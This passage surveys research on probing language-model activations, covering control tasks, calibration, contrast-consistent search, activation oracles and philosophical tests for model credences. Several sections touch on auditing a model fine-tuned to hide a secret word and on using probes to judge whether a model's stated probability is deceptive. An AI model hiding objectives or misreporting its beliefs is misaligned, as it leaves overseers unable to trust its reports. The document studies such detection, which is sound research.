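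The analyst also decides what to look for. As *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, a probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined well enough to label.

### Whether the label can be decoded

Three claims that people may infer from a successful probe each need their own test: that the activations contain the information, that the probe's probabilities are accurate, and that the network uses the information.

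| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The label can be decoded from the activation | Accuracy on new cases, compared with control tasks and with predictions from the text alone |
| The probe is calibrated | Its outputs compared with frequencies on new cases |
| The network uses the information | A change to the information in the activation, followed by a check of the network's behaviour |

Accuracy alone is not enough to support the first claim, because a probe with many weights can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags and 71.2 per cent of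 the random ones right. A probe with a hidden layer of ten units scored 97.2 and 80.6 per cent, and one with 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The 1,000-unit probe's success on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. A probe can memorise any list of tags more easily when the activations clearly encode which word they belong to. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is why ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second on real tags but a smaller gap between accuracy on real and random tags.

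A control task also has to preserve any shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from early positions worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The control probes therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

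Yuan and colleagues report that their probe identified Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers on 200 new problems with an AUROC of 0.95. For the four other models they tested on new problems, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.85. After the first step of reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the text. However, the text classifier only weighted individual words, so a better classifier might have found more in the text.

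A probe's accuracy also needs comparing with the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted with about 75 per cent accuracy whether six models' answers were correct. For Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, a classifier that used hidden activations was 75.9 per cent accurate. The base rate was 69.9 per cent, and asking the model for its confidence in its answer gave 78.9 per cent. The activations were more useful for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the classifier was 78.2 per cent accurate, compared with a base rate of 56.7 per cent and 72.7 per cent from asking the model.

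### Whether the probe is calibrated

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to predict news events. The model reads a question, usually with some news articles, reasons about it, then gives an answer and states the probability that it is correct. A probe reads activations from late in the reasoning and predicts the same event. The researchers also trained probes on two general-purpose GLM models. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on new cases.

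| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Sky Sports | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

On the main test, answers with a stated probability of 0.93 were correct 70 per cent of the time, and those at 0.75 were correct 44 per cent of the time. The probe was better calibrated in every row, but a probe's calibration, like a network's, depends on the cases it is applied to. This probe's error was three times as large on the Al Jazeera questions as on the main test.

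The probe and the stated confidence ranked the main test's answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so the probe's advantage there was in the scale of its probabilities. Some of that advantage probably came from the labels, because training adjusted the probe to how often answers like these were correct, and the stated confidences had no such correction.

A fairer test, on mathematics problems, also recalibrated the alternatives to the probe. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the model's stated confidence, once recalibrated, had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe ranked answers better. Without that training, the probe's ECE was 0.083 and the best alternative's was 0.270. Activations can therefore hold useful information missing from the outputs, but a probe isn't always the best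 source of a calibrated probability.

Probes that took an attention-weighted average of the forecaster's activations ranked answers about as well as probes that measured how the activations varied together, but the averaging probes were persistently overconfident. Both kinds used the same network's activations, so the difference in calibration came from the probes' design.

### Whether the network uses the information

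*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the activations and measuring how the model's predictions change. It found that just because a property is easy to decode doesn't mean the model uses it for its main task.

Yuan and colleagues tried to use their error signal to improve answers. Subtracting the probe's direction during generation changed accuracy by between -6 and +4 percentage points. Mixing the activations equally with those from a correct solution reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 65 per cent to zero, because the output became incoherent. When they generated 12 solutions and chose the one with the lowest error score, that solution was correct 62 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a majority vote. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can detect errors but not correct them.

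The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Incoherent output shows that the mixture disrupted the computation, which could happen whether or not the model uses the error signal. Choosing among finished solutions tests how well the probe ranks them. In another test, subtracting part of the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent. The model's scores in that test were all close to multiples of one fifteenth, so it may have solved only two more problems.

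A probe's weights can also be the wrong direction to steer in. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish the direction that best separates two classes from the direction that moves an activation from one class to the other. Suppose a true statement adds (1, 0) to an activation and a cheerful tone adds (1, 1). The weights (1, -1) detect truth and ignore tone, because their dot product with (1, 1) is zero. But adding (1, -1) to an activation adds truth twice and subtracts the cheerful tone once. The network may therefore still use the information about truth even if this steering fails to produce the expected behaviour.

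### Accuracy signals and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. The accuracy probe used activations from before the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, when Miao and Ungar grouped the questions into bins, its output correlated at 0.80 with the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct. The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents its likely accuracy separately from the confidence it states.

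Perpendicular weights are weak evidence of a gap, because they can still give the same output. Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) do so when the two inputs always agree, as in the earlier letter example. The poor calibration of the stated numbers is more direct evidence.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence. They recalibrated the probe's estimate for each question on held-out data and steered the model so that its stated confidence would match that estimate. The ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

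The experiment shows that the steered direction affects stated confidence. On mathematics problems, different steering strengths moved Mistral's average confidence from 23 to 99 per cent. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses its own accuracy signal, because the researchers' software reads the signal and chooses the steering strength. The number the model then writes is, in effect, the probe's recalibrated estimate.

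### Probability rules instead of labels

Labels are a problem when people don't know the answers or share a misconception. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without them. The analyst turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records an activation for each. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and likewise for "No", removes most of the difference between the two words. The probe gives the statements probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, and training minimises the average of

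(p₊ + p₋ - 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy it, so the confidence term, on the right, favours outputs near 0 and 1. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe using whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 per cent accurate. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option was chosen equally often, were 67.2 per cent accurate, and logistic regression trained with labels was 83.7 per cent accurate. When misleading examples in the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, the accuracy of CCS did not fall.

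Outputs can follow a rule of probability without being calibrated. Outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 have a loss of 0.09, while outputs of 1 and 0 have a loss of zero, whichever statement is true. The loss is lowest at complete certainty even if the activations don't show which statement is true, so it gives no reason to read an output of 0.7 as a 70 per cent chance of truth.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, can give a probe zero loss. Let h be 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 - h. The consistency term is then (h + 1 - h - 1)² = 0, and the confidence term is zero because one of the two outputs is always 0.

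The proof shows that such probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. In their experiments, training sometimes found the wrong feature. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and many CCS probes perfectly predicted which word had been added. When the prompts stated what a character called Alice thought of each review, the probes learned Alice's opinion.

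Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, partly remedy this by grouping similar pairs of activations and normalising each group separately, which removes much of the effect of the added words. For Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy on the random-word test from about 0.5 to 0.77, while a probe with labels reached 0.94. They acknowledge that their method doesn't separate knowledge from simulated knowledge, such as the beliefs of a character in the text.

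Schouten and Bloem tested how much each term of the CCS loss contributes. Average accuracy on five datasets was between 81 and 100 per cent with only the confidence term, and between 60 and 70 per cent with only the consistency term. They found that the confidence term favours directions in which the activations vary most, and in these datasets that variation often reflects whether a statement is true. The rule that probabilities add up to one therefore explains little of CCS's success by itself. Their own version requires the outputs for a statement and its negation to cancel out relative to how much the activations vary in that direction. It did about as well as CCS without depending on random starting weights.

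### A model that always answers yes

CCS assumes that activations can contain correct answers that the model doesn't give. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme case. In each of 1,200 trials, they gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. It followed in exactly half of the trials, but the model answered "YES" every time. A logistic probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures that were not in the probe's training set, and classified 89.8 per cent of the trials correctly.

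Most of this information was also in the model's output logits. The "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit, which is the log-odds between the two answers, had an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe. This difference was positive in every trial, so the model always chose "YES". Accuracy rose to 81.0 per cent when the researchers fitted a threshold on other logical structures and required a difference of about 2.93, or odds of 19 to 1, before counting the answer as "YES". Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the average difference close to zero and raised accuracy to 81.4 per cent.

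The main error was a constant added to the log-odds, as a wrong base rate would cause. Temperature scaling can't remove such a constant. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.010 and 0.008 higher than that of the logit difference.

Part of the probe's signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817. The premises mattered more when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one but swapped their roles, with an AUROC of 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. On another task, which required following a long path on a grid, the probe scored 0.581 and the logit difference 0.538, so the method doesn't find a hidden answer on every task.

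Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write their own conclusions. Ten surface features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness about as well as or better than the probes. None of these tests altered the activations, so the results show what can be decoded from them but not whether the model uses that information.

### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. The oracle reads a prompt with placeholder tokens and adds the other model's activation h, rescaled, to its own activation r at each placeholder:

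new r = r + ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

An activation oracle gives its answer without a probability. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to supply one. In the test, four oracles had to name the secret word, one of 20, that a model had been fine-tuned to hint at without ever writing. Each method had 6,000 samples per oracle. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four oracles.

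| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the word it writes | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
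| Probability of each word on the list of 20 | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracle's written confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In two samples from a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle stated 100 per cent confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. Agreement among sampled answers was 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one.

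Scoring the 20 listed words gave the highest accuracy and the best ranking. When oracles answered freely, they often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right word. Scoring only the listed words excludes these generic words, but it gives the oracle's probability for a word given both the activations and the assumption that the secret is on the list.

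Torrielli and colleagues consider the case with no list and no labelled examples the hardest and the most important for auditing, because an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know in advance what it is. They suggest using the confidence from free answers to decide which answers to check by hand first. This requires a good ranking but not calibrated probabilities.

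## When an internal quantity counts as a degree of belief

A credence is a degree of belief, such as a forecaster's 25 per cent confidence that it will rain today. A number read from a network needs more than calibration to count as the network's credence, because a probe's probability is the probe's estimate even when it is well calibrated.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating something inside a language model as a belief. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

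| Condition | Test | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Score the readout on settled facts that the model should know | The unsupervised probes that detected "Banana" or "Shed" instead of judging film reviews |
| Coherence | Compare readouts for a claim, its negation and its paraphrases | A readout of 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.8 for "Paris is not in France" |
| Uniformity | Apply the same readout to a new subject | A readout that works for sizes of numbers but not for locations of cities |
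| Use | Change the activation and see whether behaviour changes to match | A model that still recommends an umbrella after researchers make "umbrellas keep people dry" read as false |

For credences, accuracy means a good score under a strictly proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well. But on any list of settled facts, other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements without negations. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. A probe that detected only familiar pairings, like Paris and France, would fail in this way.

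Coherence isn't sufficient either, since the previous section showed that any yes-or-no feature of a question can give two probabilities that add up to one. There is also some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence, because a better method might still find a common representation. They treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A network that tracked truth differently for each subject might have beliefs in some sense, but no single probe could read them all.

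Use is the hardest condition to test, because what a model should do with a belief depends on its goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs, but they would write different things.

Herrmann and Levinstein do not conclude that language models lack beliefs, and they reject the argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have any. Their reason is that a training goal doesn't determine how a system achieves it. For example, humans form many true beliefs even though evolution selected them for reproduction rather than for having true beliefs.

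### Where philosophers look for credences

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that when researchers write that a model is 90 per cent confident, they are literally describing a state of the model, and the description can be false. They think it at least plausible that language models have credences, though they find the evidence inconclusive. But even if models do have credences, the usual experimental methods may not track them, and most published claims about them would then be false.

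In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets a more ambitious goal called thought logging, which means recording a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and credences over time. Detecting concepts is not enough for this, because activations for "kill" and "humans" could be part of "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either of these could be a goal, a belief or something the system is only supposing. A probe output of 0.9 for a statement doesn't by itself show which of these attitudes the system has.

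Chalmers also separates beliefs active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would hold in its weights. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is inactive. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes that a system can have without a mind, as when a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70.

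Researchers who use probes look for beliefs inside the system, but some philosophers consider only its behaviour. In the 1970s, David Lewis asked how to work out a person's beliefs from all the physical facts about them, while Donald Davidson allowed only facts about behaviour. Interpretationism, a related view, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. On this view, a credence need not be a number stored anywhere in the network.

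### Credences inferred from behaviour

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number per case could predict a model's behaviour. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had a single degree of belief z, and that for each kind of decision

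log-odds of acting = α + β log [z/(1-z)]

They fitted α and β on some cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

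The decisions also show whether a model applies its belief consistently. One prompt might tell the model to act if the probability is above one third, and another might offer a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Both prompts should lead to the same decision. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept the bet than to act under the stated threshold, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

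These results are good evidence that capable models have credences in the interpretationist sense, at least for simple decisions. They don't show that the activations contain z, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every prediction and still deny that the model believes anything.

They also asked whether a belief belongs to the network or to one conversation with it. They had two models write several pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked the model for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The same weights can therefore support different credences in different conversations, and a probe applied to one conversation measures at most the credence there.

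### Whether the probabilities fit together

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5, and exactly one of them will happen. Someone who accepts these probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay 1 if the event happens would buy both tickets for 1.10 and get back exactly 1, losing 0.10 whichever event happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

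Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' answers to forecasting questions. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they found one in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. But a model with its earlier answer of 0.6 in context can subtract it from 1, so consistent answers within one conversation are weaker evidence of a single underlying credence.

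Calibration doesn't guarantee this kind of agreement. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, describe a system that gives a claim a 0.7 chance of being supported and a 0.6 chance of not being supported. They compared Jev, a commercial model designed to return probabilities, with Qwen3.8-27B, whose reasoning mode they switched off. They asked each model whether each of three labels applied to a text and, in a separate request, whether it did not. The table covers 480 pairs of questions.

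| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability that the first token is "yes" | 0.293 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability that it writes | 0.122 | 1.05 |

Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, as measured by its first-token probabilities. Its written probabilities erred in the opposite direction on average. The two methods therefore can't both be measuring the same coherent set of credences.

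Newer reasoning models pass most simple checks of this kind. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them a harder one, based on the law of total probability. Suppose a model reads a news source's record and gives a 0.7 probability that the source is careful. It also says that a reported claim has a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The claim's probability should then be

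0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

If the model outputs 0.85 when asked directly, the two answers differ by 0.47 nats. The average difference was 0.08 nats for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Potash also reworded some questions to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average difference of 0.26 nats. GLM's differences mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's tended to persist, so averaging would help less. In every model, larger differences went with larger errors, partly because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong.

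A model can do well on these tests without storing a credence between questions, because its answers will be coherent if it works out each one correctly from the same records. An interpretationist could still say that such a model has a belief, but someone looking for an internal representation would need more evidence.

### Whether credences change correctly

A credence should also respond to evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this on base models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one example, the text names the writer's favourite author as either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the writer prefers reading social observers. For two options c1 and c2 and evidence x, Bayes' rule requires

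change in log [P(c1)/P(c2)] = log [P(x | c1)/P(x | c2)]

Imran and colleagues used models' token probabilities to measure both the log-likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence and the change it caused in the model's log-odds. Under Bayes' rule the two are equal, so plotting one against the other should give a slope of 1. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.74 but the slope was only 0.46, so evidence with a log-likelihood ratio of 2 nats moved the model's log-odds by about 0.9 nats. Larger models were more consistent, but every model tested had a slope below 1. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of writing some words may be a poor measure of credence in what the words say.

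Filbry and colleagues instead gave models the prior and all the likelihoods for a puzzle about fictional proteins. The models' posteriors were far from correct without reasoning, but newer models came close to the exact answer when they could reason first. When it could also run code, Gemini-2.5-Pro could approximate posteriors that have no exact formula. This is strong evidence that models can apply Bayes' rule to numbers in a prompt, but it doesn't show that their own credences change in the same way.

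Beliefs read from activations and from text can also differ in how well they follow Bayes' rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, in strategic games, beliefs read from activations initially followed the rule more closely than the beliefs the models stated. Updating became less Bayesian as the games went on.

### How well a belief survives alongside others

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied whether a belief persists when a model considers it together with other statements. They tested 12 models on statements about the locations of cities, the medical uses of drugs and the meanings of words. They used probes that classify each statement as true, false or neither, and interpreted these classes as belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. The examples of "neither" use invented names,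 such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." A probe with only two outputs would have to divide all its probability between true and false, even for these statements.

Dies and colleagues converted the probe's raw scores into probabilities with a logistic regression, fitted on about 20 per cent of the statements, which they had kept out of the probe's training. They then applied the probe to a separate test set. They set the threshold t to the lowest "true" probability among the statements that the probe classed as beliefs, which was 0.478 for Llama-3.1-70B on statements about cities.

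The stability of a belief P was measured by combining P with every other statement x that the model did not disbelieve, in the form "Given x, P." A second probe estimated the probability that each combined statement was true. The stability of P is the share of these probabilities that exceed t. For example, if 880 of 1,000 do, the stability is 0.88.

In the median model, average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for words and 0.71 for drugs. The strength of a model's belief explained less than half of the variation in stability. The probabilities almost never satisfied the exact coherence rules for conditional statements, but the typical correction needed was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 per probability.

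Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the models whether each belief was true and challenged each answer three times with questions such as "Are you sure about that?" The probability of the original answer moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. This is modest evidence that stability predicts behaviour, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one.

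What the score measures is less clear. In training, a combined statement had the same label as P whenever x was true, or was neither true nor false. If both probes classified every statement correctly and with confidence, every true belief would therefore have a stability of 1. A lower score could mean that the model's belief weakens when x is added, or only that the second probe is less reliable on the longer sentence. Another way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked beliefs similarly but moved most scores close to 1, so the size of a score depends on the estimation method.

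Dies and colleagues also caution that calibrating the probe does not make its outputs the model's own credences. They calibrated it to labels that record facts about cities, drugs and words, rather than which statements the model accepts.

### When two readings disagree

Suppose a bank uses a language model to check payments and blocks any payment with a fraud probability above 80 per cent. For one payment, a probe gives a probability of 90 per cent, but the model's written answer gives 60 per cent. The bank would block the payment if it used the probe's estimate, but not if it used the written one.

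The bank can make this decision without knowing the model's credence. It can look up past payments with the same two readings and count the frauds. If 75 out of 100 were fraudulent, the probability of fraud given both readings is 0.75, and the bank should let the payment through. Each method could still be calibrated on its own, because the payments that the probe puts at 90 per cent include many for which the model writes a different number.

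The model's credence matters if the bank wants to know whether the model is honest. As Smolin and Wilder point out, deception means knowingly misleading someone. If the model's credence is 0.9, its written answer of 60 per cent understates the risk as the model estimates it. But the probe may be using information that doesn't affect the model's answers, or it may have learned the wrong base rate from its training cases. In either case, the disagreement between the probe and the written answer is not evidence of dishonesty.

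The bank could test this by offering the model a choice in which blocking a payment gains one point if it is fraudulent and loses three if it isn't. Blocking is worthwhile only if the probability of fraud is above 0.75, so a model that follows the payoffs should block at a credence of 0.9 but not at 0.6. Researchers could also change the activations along the direction that the probe reads and see whether the choice changes. If the model acts as though the probability were 0.9 when it is offered a bet and 0.6 when it is given an instruction, it may have no single credence, in which case its written answer isn't misreporting one.
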